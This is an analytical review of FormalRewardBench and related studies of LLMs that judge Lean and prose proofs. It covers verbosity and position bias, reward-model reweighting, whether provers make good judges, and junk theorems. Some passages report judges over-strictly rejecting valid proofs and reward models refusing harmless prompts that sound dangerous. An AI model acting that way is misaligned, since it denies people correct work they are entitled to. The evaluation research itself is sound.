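Low scores also have two plausible explanations. The judge may favor long, sophisticated-looking proofs, or it may lose track of the proof state in a long proof and miss the error. Both can be true of the same judge.

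A judge that loses track and guesses at random should still score about 25%, so a score of 2% must have another cause, which could be a preference for long proofs or a habit of picking the first proof when in doubt. The published totals for CompassJudger-14B fit either explanation. The model got every Python pair right, so all its failures are on the 200 Lean pairs. It was wrong in both orders on 102 of those and changed its answer with the order on another 60. Its 49 failures on verbose proofs could all belong to either group.

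A good deal of evidence shows that some LLM judges favor longer answers regardless of quality, a tendency called verbosity bias. Researchers documented it soon after LLM judges came into use, and Norman and colleagues cite effects of 20–40% from the 2023 literature. In their own tests on ordinary chatbot answers, the bias had almost disappeared, and the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges.

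However, a different test of some of the same models gives a very different picture. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, made 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share on which it picked the shorter one:

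| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Correlation found by Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, and those differences may decide most verdicts. Soumik's pairs differ in little else, so they are better evidence of how padding affects a judge's verdict. In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer was cut off, and all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The judges that tended to reject padded answers therefore still usually chose the longer answer when it was better.

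The kind of padding also matters. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built answers from true and false statements and added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to some answers. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, but it penalized obvious filler. The effect of elaboration varied across 15 judges. It multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about six for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only about 1.15 for GPT-5.1 and 1.05 for Claude Opus 4.8 (which they tested on only one set of answers). For Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the odds by about 40%. A verbose Lean proof full of lemmas looks much more like elaboration than filler, so it would probably appeal to the weaker judges.

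There is some direct evidence for proofs in ordinary prose. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that 80% of the 20 largest grading disagreements involved sophisticated presentation combined with fundamental logical errors. This is suggestive, but many of the proofs that caused no disagreement may have looked just as sophisticated.

Evidence that models lose track comes from proof writing. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from each faulty proof and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. A typical error was to conclude `A15` from "`A16` or `A15`". Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, recognised all 928 errors, gave counterexamples, and on average rated the questions between trivial and easy. The models evidently knew the rules they had broken but didn't apply them reliably in the middle of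 a long proof.

A judge reading a long proof could fail in the same way. But reading is a different task from writing, and these questions listed every assumption the step relied on, whereas a judge of a Lean proof has to track the assumptions itself.

### Crossing length with correctness

To separate the two explanations, each theorem needs four proofs: a short correct one, a short wrong one, and padded versions of both. This is a padded correct proof of the earlier theorem `lt_chain`:

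```
theorem lt_chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a < c := by
  have e1 : a ≤ b := Nat.le_of_lt h1
  have e2 : b ≤ c := Nat.le_of_lt h2
  have e3 : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans e1 e2
  exact lt_trans h1 h2
```

The three `have` lines are true and look like progress, but the last line doesn't use them. Swapping `h1` and `h2` in the last line gives the padded wrong proof. Deleting the `have` lines from the correct and wrong proofs gives a short version of each, so the wrong proof has the same error at both lengths.

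Lean has to recheck all four, because padding can repair a broken proof. If the proof ends with `linarith`, for example, an extra `have` could supply the missing fact.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou used similar padding in a proof-checking test. They added irrelevant premises to randomly chosen steps of correct proofs, which can't make a valid step invalid. They then broke 53 of the 300 proofs, for example by negating a step's conclusion, and used a program to confirm that the altered steps were wrong.

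Suppose two judges accept or reject each of the four proofs separately, with these made-up acceptance rates:

| Proof | Judge that likes length | Judge that loses track |
|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 60% | 60% |
| Short, wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Padded, correct | 80% | 40% |
| Padded, wrong | 40% | 40% |

If the test contains only short correct proofs and padded wrong ones, as the verbose pairs are supposed to, the judges look identical because both accept 60% of the correct proofs and 40% of the wrong ones. The other two rows show that padding makes the first judge 20 percentage points more likely to accept any proof and stops the second from distinguishing correct proofs from wrong ones.

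The number to compute is the interaction, which is how much padding reduces Youden's $J$ (the acceptance rate for correct proofs minus the rate for wrong ones):

$$I = J_{\text{short}} - J_{\text{padded}}$$

For the judge that favors length, $I$ is (60 − 20) − (80 − 40) = 0 points. For the judge that loses track, it is (60 − 20) − (40 − 40) = 40 points. The average change in acceptance measures the bias toward length, which is +20 points for the first judge and zero for the second.

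With 50 theorems, the standard error of $I$ is about 13 points, so the test would probably detect an interaction of 40 points but could easily miss one of 20. With 200 theorems, the standard error falls below 7 points.

$I$ can also be misleading when a judge already accepts nearly every correct proof. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of short correct proofs and 40% of short wrong ones, and padding lowers its acceptance threshold by one standard deviation. It then accepts 99.6% of padded correct proofs and 77% of padded wrong ones. $J$ falls from 55 points to 22, although the judge's ability to tell correct proofs from wrong ones, measured by $d'$, stays at 1.9. The interaction is therefore worth calculating in $d'$ as well.

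The design also works with side-by-side comparisons. Let $q$ be how strongly correctness attracts a judge and $c$ how strongly length does, and suppose that both act on the log-odds of its choice. With position effects averaged out, the chance that it picks a short correct proof over a padded wrong one is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q - c)}}$$

When the incorrect proof is padded, a judge with $q = 1$ and $c = 0$ picks the correct proof 73% of the time, and so does a judge with $q = 3$ and $c = 2$. More pairs of this kind can't distinguish these judges, because the result depends only on $q - c$. When the correct proof is padded instead, the exponent contains $q + c$, so the first judge still scores 73% but the second scores 99%.

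Xu and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If every answer appears at only one length and its quality is unknown, comparisons alone can't separate quality from a judge's preference for length. Increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold gave them no information about how much each contributed. Showing the judge terse and verbose versions of the same content solved the problem, because the versions have the same quality and any preference between them must be for length or position.

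Tests of judges on images and text already use parts of this design. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus accuracy when it is shorter. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a test that pairs long correct reasoning with short incorrect reasoning, and the reverse. But a judge that loses track in long answers could do equally badly in both arrangements, so detecting this problem also requires pairs of short answers and pairs of long ones.

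### RM-Bench

RM-Bench, the general test of reward models by Liu and colleagues, contains all these combinations. GPT-4o wrote the correct and the incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts, except for some harmful answers in the safety section. The three styles are concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the chat section, the correct answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens (word fragments) in these styles.

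Liu and colleagues group the nine pairings of styles into three splits:

| Correct answer | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Formatted | easy | easy | normal |

On the easy split, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model biased toward elaboration scores higher than it otherwise would. The same bias lowers its score on the hard split. Random guessing scores 50% on all three splits.

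In one of their examples, the correct answer states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer of the same length has "entanglement" instead. One reward model gave them 4.48 and 4.47, respectively. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, a change about 19 times as large as the one caused by the error.

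In the original 2024 results, Skywork-Reward scored 89.0% on the easy split, 74.7% on the normal split and 46.6% on the hard split. On hard mathematics pairs, it scored only 28.4%.

The pattern persists in work from September 2026. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model released in 2024, on a standard collection of preference pairs. They point out that in open collections of this kind, the longer answer is the preferred one 56–63% of the time, and that reward models amplify this imbalance. To counteract it, they estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on the three splits. They then reweighted the pairs to make the model worse on the easy split and better on the hard one, and trained it again:

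| Pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, before | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| All subjects, after | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics, before | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Mathematics, after | 77.3% | 58.4% | 35.2% |

The improvement on the hard split is real but unsurprising, since the weights were chosen to produce it. More interestingly, accuracy on the normal split barely changed. Reweighting reduced the model's preference for elaborate answers without making it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in the same style.

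The mathematics results are the closest to Lean proofs. The formulas adapted from Jacoby's memory experiments give a verification score of 0.887 − 0.786 = 0.10 before reweighting and 0.125 after. The surface preference score, where 0.5 means no preference, falls from 0.87 to 0.74. So the original model verified little and chose mostly by style, while the retrained model relied somewhat less on style but verified hardly any more.

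Penalizing length can also reduce accuracy when the longer answer is better. For harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is usually a short refusal. On the normal split, the retrained model's accuracy for these prompts fell from 92.2% to 75.4%.

RM-Bench's three splits are less useful for detecting when a judge loses track in a long answer. The normal split averages the pairs in which both answers are concise with those in which both are elaborate, so a model that judges short answers well but loses track in long ones can score the same as a model that is mediocre at both. Anyone with the nine separate results can compare those pairs directly. But RM-Bench's concise answers are GPT-4o's summaries of detailed ones, and a summary may leave out the step that contained the error. With Lean proofs, the test designer can use a script to delete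 the padding, leave the faulty line unchanged, and run the type checker again.

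## What the five error types show together

The two remaining error types in FormalRewardBench are Python programs and forced mistakes. Most models trained as judges got nearly all the Python pairs right but did worse than chance on the forced mistakes.

### Python in place of a proof

For the Python pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 received a Lean theorem and an instruction to output only Python code. This is the paper's own example, with the theorem renamed:

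```
theorem small_sum : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
# Python verification
assert 2 + 2 == 4
print("Verified!")
```

The line that starts with `#` is a Python comment, `assert` stops the program if the condition after it is false, and the last line prints a message. Lean can't parse this as a proof, and the judge only has to detect that one of the two candidates isn't written in Lean. The program is right about the arithmetic, and its check is complete in this case. For a theorem about all natural numbers, such as `x + y = y + x`, a program like this could test only finitely many cases.

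CompassJudger-14B got all 50 pairs right in both orders, and Selene-1-70B got 96% of them right. Claude Opus 4.5 got 72%, and GPT-5.2 got 38%. Ulusan and colleagues write that most judge models and most frontier models (their term for general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) reach 94–100%. Their tables support this only for the judge models. Five of the seven judge models with published scores are in that range, but none of the seven frontier models is, and the frontier models average 42%.

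GPT-5.2 can surely tell Python from Lean, so its low score on the Python pairs must have another cause. Missing results may be part of it. Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the five error types add up to 140 correct pairs out of 250, or 56.0%, but its published total is 59.8%, which matches 140 out of 234. The totals of five other frontier models also fit 234 pairs. It looks as though 16 pairs had no usable result for these models, and the totals leave those pairs out while the scores by type count them as failures. If 14 of the 16 were Python pairs, Opus would have 36 out of 36 on that type, but GPT-5.2 would still have only 19 out of 36.

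Another possible cause is strictness. A judge that wrongly decides the Lean proof fails too has no good reason to prefer either candidate. With pointwise scoring, it may give both the same low score, which counts as a failure. GPT-5.2 is prone to rejecting correct proofs, at least those in ordinary prose. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same proofs with three judging prompts. The prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs) by 27.3%, and it made models in general reject more correct proofs.

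GPT-4o scored 30% on the Python pairs, barely better than chance, while RISE-Judge-7B, a much smaller model, scored 96%. GPT-4o's low score suggests a problem with the procedure, such as an unclear prompt or a scoring program that parsed its answers incorrectly. The same problem would probably have lowered the frontier models' scores on the Lean pairs too.

### Mistakes typical of provers

For the forced mistakes, Claude had to complete a theorem with an incorrect proof containing a typical error. Besides the common errors already described, the prompt lists missing cases, misused induction hypotheses, variables used outside their scope, and misunderstandings of the proof state after a tactic. This is the paper's example, with the theorem and its variable renamed:

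```
theorem plus_zero (m : Nat) : m + 0 = m := by
  rw [Nat.zero_add]
```

`Nat.zero_add` is the fact that `0 + n = n`, so `rw` looks for a sum that starts with zero. The only sum in the goal is `m + 0`, so Lean reports an error. The proof needs `Nat.add_zero`, the fact that `n + 0 = n`.

This example could also be a minimal edit, because it differs from a correct proof by one name. But Claude wrote the actual forced mistakes without seeing the correct proof, so the two proofs in a pair can differ in approach and style as well as in correctness.

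The list of errors is fairly realistic. In *MathAdv* (2026), a study of theorem provers, many failed proofs started from a reasonable idea and resembled valid Lean, but broke at a missing step, an unsuitable tactic or a library fact that doesn't exist. Some also repeated themselves without making progress, which isn't on Claude's list.

Claude Opus 4.5 got 50% of these pairs right in both orders, GPT-5.2 got 46%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 42%. Selene had the highest score of the seven judge models, at 18%, and CompassJudger-14B got 12%. All seven were below the 25% expected from coin flips. Ulusan and colleagues say the pairs are difficult because a judge must track the proof state from one tactic to the next. That would explain why a judge fails to beat 25%, but not why it scores so far below.

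### Who wrote the wrong proof

The table shows position-consistent accuracy on all five types, grouped by who wrote the wrong proof's code. A prover wrote most or all of the code for minimal edits and commented proofs, while Claude wrote everything for the other three types.

| Judge | Minimal edits | Commented | Forced mistakes | Verbose | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 52% | 50% | 60% | 72% |
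| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 40% | 46% | 36% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 20% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 44% | 18% | 20% | 96% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 34% | 12% | 2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32% | 44% | 14% | 4% | 94% |
| Average of 7 frontier models | 33% | 32% | 33% | 34% | 42% |
| Average of 7 judge models | 27% | 29% | 10% | 9% | 88% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored higher on verbose proofs than on minimal edits, while Selene, CompassJudger-14B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 24 to 28 points lower. With 50 pairs per type, the 95% margin of error is up to 14 percentage points for a single score and up to about 20 for a difference between two types. The two increases could therefore be due to chance, but the three drops are too large for that. All seven judge models did worse on the verbose proofs. Among the frontier models, five did better, one did equally well,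 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 36 points.

The judge models did almost as badly on the forced mistakes as on the verbose proofs, even though the prompt for forced mistakes doesn't ask for a long proof. A bias toward long proofs is therefore a less convincing explanation for their low scores on the verbose ones.

In both types, Claude wrote the wrong proof and DeepSeek-Prover wrote the correct one. The judge models were close to chance when both proofs came mainly from provers and far below it when one came from Claude. The simplest explanation is that they favor Claude's style of Lean or penalize DeepSeek-Prover's. Claude's proofs may have clearer names, more comments or a more familiar layout. The preference doesn't extend to everything Claude writes, since the same models nearly always rejected its Python.

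Position bias can also push a score below 25%, but it doesn't fully explain some models' scores. CompassJudger-14B was right in both orders on only seven of the 100 forced and verbose pairs. Even if all 60 pairs where its answer changed with the order were among these 100, it would have picked the wrong proof in both orders on the remaining 33. A judge that guessed would be right in both orders about as often as it was wrong in both.

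Ulusan and colleagues blame the judge models' training, which they think teaches the models to discriminate on surface features but not to do deep formal reasoning. However, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model that isn't trained as a judge, scores almost the same as CompassJudger-14B. The weakness may come from the older open models that developers used to build the judges. For example, RISE-Judge and LMUnit are both versions of Qwen2.5.

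A fairer test would have the same author for both proofs. Ulusan and colleagues already had some of the material, because the verbose candidates that the rejection filter discarded are long, elaborate and correct proofs by Claude. They could have paired each one with a long, elaborate and incorrect proof by the same model.

### Overall scores

Ulusan and colleagues divide their 26 models into four groups:

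| Group | Models | Best pointwise | Average pointwise | Best pairwise | Average pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 8 | 70.1% | 51% | 59.8% | 36% |
| Judge models | 8 | 52.8% | 35% | 44.4% | 34% |
| Other general-purpose models | 4 | 39.8% | 31% | 37.6% | 23% |
| Provers | 6 | 36.4% | 18% | 24.4% | 8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the best score under both methods. Con-J-Qwen2-7B is the best judge model pointwise and Selene is the best pairwise.

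The Python pairs are a fifth of the benchmark and account for much of the judge models' success. On the other 200 pairs, where both candidates are in Lean, the seven judge models with scores by type average 19% pairwise, the same as the best prover, Gödel-Prover-V2-32B. The frontier models average 33%. Ulusan and colleagues found that judge models substantially outperform provers, but on the Lean pairs this holds for the average judge model only against the weaker provers.

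Some of the pointwise totals depend on very few pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a total of 50.9%, the third-highest of the frontier models, but its scores by error type add up to only 28 passes. Since 28 is 50.9% of 55, the model probably gave usable scores on just 55 of the 250 pairs. If the missing pairs counted as failures, its total would be 11.2%.

Gödel-Prover-SFT's case is worse because Ulusan and colleagues draw a conclusion from it. They cite the model, which scored 36.4% pointwise and 0.8% pairwise, as an example of strong internal scoring with high position bias. But in the results by error type, it passed 6% of the verbose pairs and none of the others. Those three pairs are far too few to show that it can score proofs.

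DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's figures contradict each other. Its pairwise scores by error type average 23.6%, but its total is 9.4%. Missing answers can't explain the gap, because leaving failed pairs out of a total can only raise it. Only the 9.4% total agrees with the published accuracies for each order.

### How the order changes the verdict

For 14 of the models, Ulusan and colleagues report accuracy with the correct proof first and with the correct proof second. The four shares below aren't in their paper but follow from these figures by simple subtraction:

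| Judge | Right in both orders | Right only when the correct proof is first | Right only when it is second | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 25.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.7% | 29.9% | 18.8% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 22.6% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44.4% | 5.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 35.2% | 20.4% | 3.6% | 40.8% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 32.0% | 1.2% | 26.4% | 40.4% |
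| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 24.4% | 12.8% | 10.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 9.4% | 85.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |

GPT-4o's four shares are all close to 25%, as random guessing would produce. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the first proof in both orders on 85.5% of pairs, so its verdicts depend almost entirely on position. Eleven of the 14 models did better when the correct proof came first. The exceptions are GPT-4o, Selene and RISE-Judge.

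Selene ranks above GPT-5.2 on position-consistent accuracy, but it is also wrong in both orders three times as often. Accuracy exceeds this error rate by 28 points for GPT-5.2 but only 10 for Selene. Selene's margin comes from the Python pairs. On the Lean pairs, it was wrong in both orders more often than it was right in both.

If these judges were used to train a prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's verdicts would mostly be noise, and showing it every pair in both orders would cancel most of them out. Selene's verdicts would remain even with both orders shown, and on proofs like these they would push the prover towards the incorrect proof more often than the correct one.

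### Are provers bad judges?

Ulusan and colleagues conclude that skill at proving theorems doesn't transfer to judging proofs. One example is Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialised version of the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that specialisation raised the share of miniF2F test problems the model solved within 32 attempts from 14% to 88%. But when it judged proofs of miniF2F theorems, it did about as well as random guessing.

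Ulusan and colleagues suggest three reasons. Provers train only on correct proofs, so they may not learn to recognise errors. Writing a valid series of tactics may also be a different skill from finding the error in an invalid one, much as a good programmer may be bad at finding bugs. Finally, judge models train on many kinds of preferences and may learn ways of evaluating answers that also work for Lean.

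The second reason is plausible and has some support outside Lean. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), training a small model to solve mathematics problems didn't improve its accuracy at checking proofs. The other two are weaker. Reinforcement learning does expose provers to failed attempts, and Gödel-Prover-V2's training also included correcting its own errors. Whatever the judge models carried over to Lean often led them to the wrong proof.

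The provers may also have failed to follow the instructions for giving a verdict. The Python pairs are good evidence for this. Gödel-Prover-V2-8B got one of the 50 right and Gödel-Prover-SFT got none, while random guessing would have got about 12. Since these models specialise in writing Lean, they are very unlikely to have compared the two candidates and preferred Python nearly every time. As noted earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably gave unusable answers too. The DeepSeek provers' pointwise totals suggest that they gave usable scores on only 161 to 175 of the 250 pairs.

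Specialisation is known to damage this kind of ability. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% on a standard test of function calling, which requires a model to write requests to other programs in a prescribed format. Chung and colleagues found that Gödel-Prover-V2 scored close to zero, even with explicit instructions to use the tools. They then trained it on just 100 examples of searching Mathlib while writing a proof, and its score rose to 83.8%. None of the examples resembled the test, so the ability must have been dormant rather than lost, and the same could be true of the ability to judge proofs.

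*LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model that nearly always picked the first proof. The task was to shorten a marked passage of a correct proof without breaking it. The model succeeded on 0.1% of 1,184 passages with a plain prompt and on 36.9% with its usual chat format and four worked examples. A reader who saw only the first figure could have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't edit proofs.

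However, the second figure overstates the skill that the better prompt revealed, because many of the passages could be deleted and a marker in the prompt identified these. A rule that deleted every marked passage would have succeeded at 36.8% of the places without a model. Where the passage needed a different tactic, the prover succeeded only 4.7% of the time. After training on examples of such edits, it succeeded 79% of the time. The prover had therefore struggled with both the format and the task, and training largely fixed both problems.

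Specialised provers can even do worse than general-purpose models at writing Lean when the task has an unfamiliar form. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on applied mathematics problems that require them to define a solution in Lean and then prove that it works. General-purpose reasoning models consistently outperformed specialised provers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the provers' loss of instruction-following ability, which they call "tactical overfitting".

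Format problems can't explain all of the provers' results. The scoring program could evidently read DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's answers, because unreadable ones would not have favoured the first proof so consistently. The model favoured that proof regardless of content. For the two small Gödel provers, though, the scores are very weak evidence of whether they can judge proofs.

Ulusan and colleagues could run several easy checks. They could report how many answers the scoring program failed to read. They could add worked examples to the prompt, as Bourigault did. Or they could skip written answers and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word. If a prover still did no better than chance, the case that skill at proving doesn't transfer to judging would be much stronger.

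### Proving and judging in general-purpose models

General-purpose models can usually follow a judging prompt, so they allow a cleaner comparison of proving and judging. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such models on writing proofs for 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams and on judging 91 proofs of the same problems. The 91 proofs were in ordinary prose, and mathematicians had labelled them. A rejection counted as correct only if the model also gave roughly the right reason.

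Better provers were much better at rejecting invalid proofs (a correlation of 0.78) but tended to be worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49), so skill at proving had a correlation of just 0.21 with the overall judging score. The best prover, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rejected 64% of the invalid proofs but accepted only 53% of the valid ones. The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120b, correctly rejected 32% and accepted 96%.

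Much of the difference is therefore in strictness. On a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in the runs that Kong and colleagues analysed, and they attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, often about conventional omissions or harmless notation. But the judges also differed in how well they distinguished valid proofs from invalid ones. When only the verdict counted, GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs in the larger set and rejected 73% of the invalid ones, which gives a Youden's $J$ of 52 points. For gpt-oss-120b, $J$ was 34 points. So GPT-5.5, the best prover, discriminated better than gpt-oss-120b, the worst, though Claude Opus 4.8, the second-best prover on undergraduate problems, also had a $J$ of only 34.

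*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence about judging. Three models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step, and each agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right. This is a modest result, since a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right. But to exceed that share, a model has to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones.

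The requirement to give the right reason would also improve a Lean benchmark. In Kong and colleagues' tests, it lowered the models' average rate of correct rejections by 12.3 points, so a good number of correct verdicts had rested on faulty or incomplete reasons. FormalRewardBench gives credit for the verdict alone. Lean reports the line where a proof fails, so a benchmark designer could ask the judge to name that line and check most answers automatically. (The reported line isn't always where the mistake began. A wrong choice early on may cause an error only several steps later.)

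### How far to trust the ranking

Over all 250 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, which is small enough to place Claude Opus 4.5 clearly ahead of the rest but too large to rank most of the models in the middle. Ulusan and colleagues argue that 250 pairs are enough because the models' running scores stabilize by then. But a running average always moves less as the number of pairs grows, and the benchmark has no more pairs to test whether the scores would remain stable.

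Claude Opus 4.5's first place is also open to suspicion because it wrote the errors. This could have helped it, if it recognises the sort of mistake it makes on purpose, or harmed it, if it likes its own style. Its lead over GPT-5.2 doesn't show a clear pattern:

| Error type | Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Minimal edits | 20 points |
| Commented proofs | 12 points |
| Forced mistakes | 4 points |
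| Verbose proofs | 24 points |
| Python programs | 34 points |

If Opus were good at spotting its own deliberate errors, it should have a large lead on both the minimal edits and the forced mistakes, but it was barely ahead on the forced mistakes. It also led on the commented proofs, where the errors came from provers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models readily reject their own invalid steps when shown them in isolation, which suggests that writing an error needn't make it much harder for a model to spot. But each of Opus's leads has a margin of error of nearly 20 points, which could hide a moderate effect in either direction. Testing the judges on a second set of errors, written by GPT-5.2, would show whether their ranking depends on which model wrote the errors.

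The choice of prompt adds further uncertainty. In Naik and colleagues' tests, smaller models overlooked many errors in prose proofs when given one general prompt. With a set of 12 specialised prompts, one of these models, GPT-OSS-120B, caught nearly all of the 140 errors in a sample at least once. Some of the specialised prompts wouldn't make good judges alone, because they also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. But requiring approval from at least eight of 12 prompt runs raised small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%. FormalRewardBench used a single prompt, so its scores show how each model performed with that prompt.

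All of these scores come from models available by early 2026, and many of the judges and provers were already old by then. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' tests on 200 prose proofs, Claude Opus 5 labelled every step correctly in 80.3% of proofs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 75.3%. Those proofs contained no Lean code, so the results can't be converted into FormalRewardBench scores, and nobody seems to have published scores on that benchmark for models this recent. Running a new judge on the whole benchmark would take only 500 side-by-side verdicts.

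## Correct code that looks wrong, and errors nobody planted

The wrong proofs in FormalRewardBench are meant to look right. A judge can also fail by rejecting correct code because it looks absurd. Of the benchmark's 250 wrong answers, 150 are deliberate, and a judge that spots deliberate errors may still miss the ones that models make when attempting a correct proof. Two projects from 2026 cover these gaps.

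### Theorems that read as nonsense

James Hanson has collected 14 "junk theorems", which look meaningless to most mathematicians but have proofs that Lean accepts. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, the collection's page on the Lean package index Reservoir, includes the theorem that the existential quantifier on the category of groups is a non-measurable set. Most of the 14 depend on the particular way that Mathlib defines something.

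Here is a much simpler one, based on an example in *MathAdv*:

```
theorem first_of_nothing : ([] : List Nat).head! = 0 := by
  rfl
```

`[]` is an empty list of natural numbers, and `.head!` takes a list's first element. The theorem therefore seems to mean that the first element of an empty list is zero, although an empty list has no first element.

Lean accepts it because every Lean function must return a value for every input. The definition of `head!`, which Lean users quoted in a discussion started by Buzzard (2022), returns the first element of a nonempty list and calls `panic!` if the list is empty. `panic!` reports an error when someone runs the program, but checking a proof doesn't run the program. In a proof, `panic!` stands for the default value of the relevant type. For natural numbers this is 0, so the goal reduces to `0 = 0`, which `rfl` proves.

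This convention can't be used to prove a false statement. According to Lean's documentation, `head!` works only for types that have a default value. A false statement is a type with no objects, so it has no default value. If the theorem ended in `= 1`, no proof of it would compile.

Division follows a similar convention, so `1 / 0` is 0. Lean users debated the reasons in a thread started by Inoue (2025), *Lean does not panic when division by zero*. Division could instead return a number or "none", but every formula that divides would then have to unpack the result. In the same thread, Hanson objected to another user's claim that mathematics has no such thing as "undefined".

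These default values can affect serious mathematics. The Riemann zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib's version must have one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, trace where it comes from. Their construction includes the step

$$\Lambda(s) = \Lambda_0(s) - \frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{1-s},$$

where $\Lambda_0$ is finite everywhere. At $s = 1$ the last term is 1/0, which Lean takes to be 0, so $\Lambda(1)$ is finite too. The construction then multiplies $\Lambda(s)$ by a factor that equals 1 at $s = 1$. The result is that Mathlib's $\zeta(1)$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma - \log 4\pi)$, or about −0.98, where $\gamma$ is Euler's constant. Hanson's list includes this value.

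Loeffler forgot to exclude $s = 1$ from his first Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function has a pole there, but its Lean definition still gives it a value, which nobody chose. If that value had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false, so Loeffler and Stoll had to prove that it wasn't.

### Understanding the trick but rejecting the code

The MathAdv project used Hanson's theorems to test four language models in August 2026. In separate conversations, each model had to predict whether a snippet compiles and explain what it means, with 180 questions of each kind. People graded the explanations from 0 to 2, depending on whether the model identified the trick.

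| Model | Right about compilation | Average score for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4% | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4% | 1.51 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro explained the snippets almost perfectly but predicted that 96% of them wouldn't compile. The MathAdv team concludes that understanding a junk theorem and trusting it to compile are separate skills, and that the models could trace the type checking but failed to because the theorems looked nonsensical.

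The first conclusion fits the data, but the second goes too far because every snippet compiles. A program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The test therefore measures how readily a model rejects odd code, but can't show whether it can tell working code from broken code. GPT-5.5 might have approved 58% of broken snippets too.

A model could also reasonably answer no, because strange-looking Lean code is usually broken, and even sensible code can fail when a library name has changed. In addition, the question about meaning asked what theorem the code is "proving", which implies that the code works, while the compilation question left this open.

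The sample is also small. If the questions were split equally, each model got 45 compilation questions, and the percentages match 26, 8, 2 and 2 right answers. Hanson's list has only 14 numbered theorems, so many of the 45 were probably repeats or closely related. Some of the newer models may also have seen the explanations during training. Hanson released the collection in December 2025, according to Reservoir's *junk-theorems* (2025). GPT-4o, which gave the worst explanations, came out well before that.

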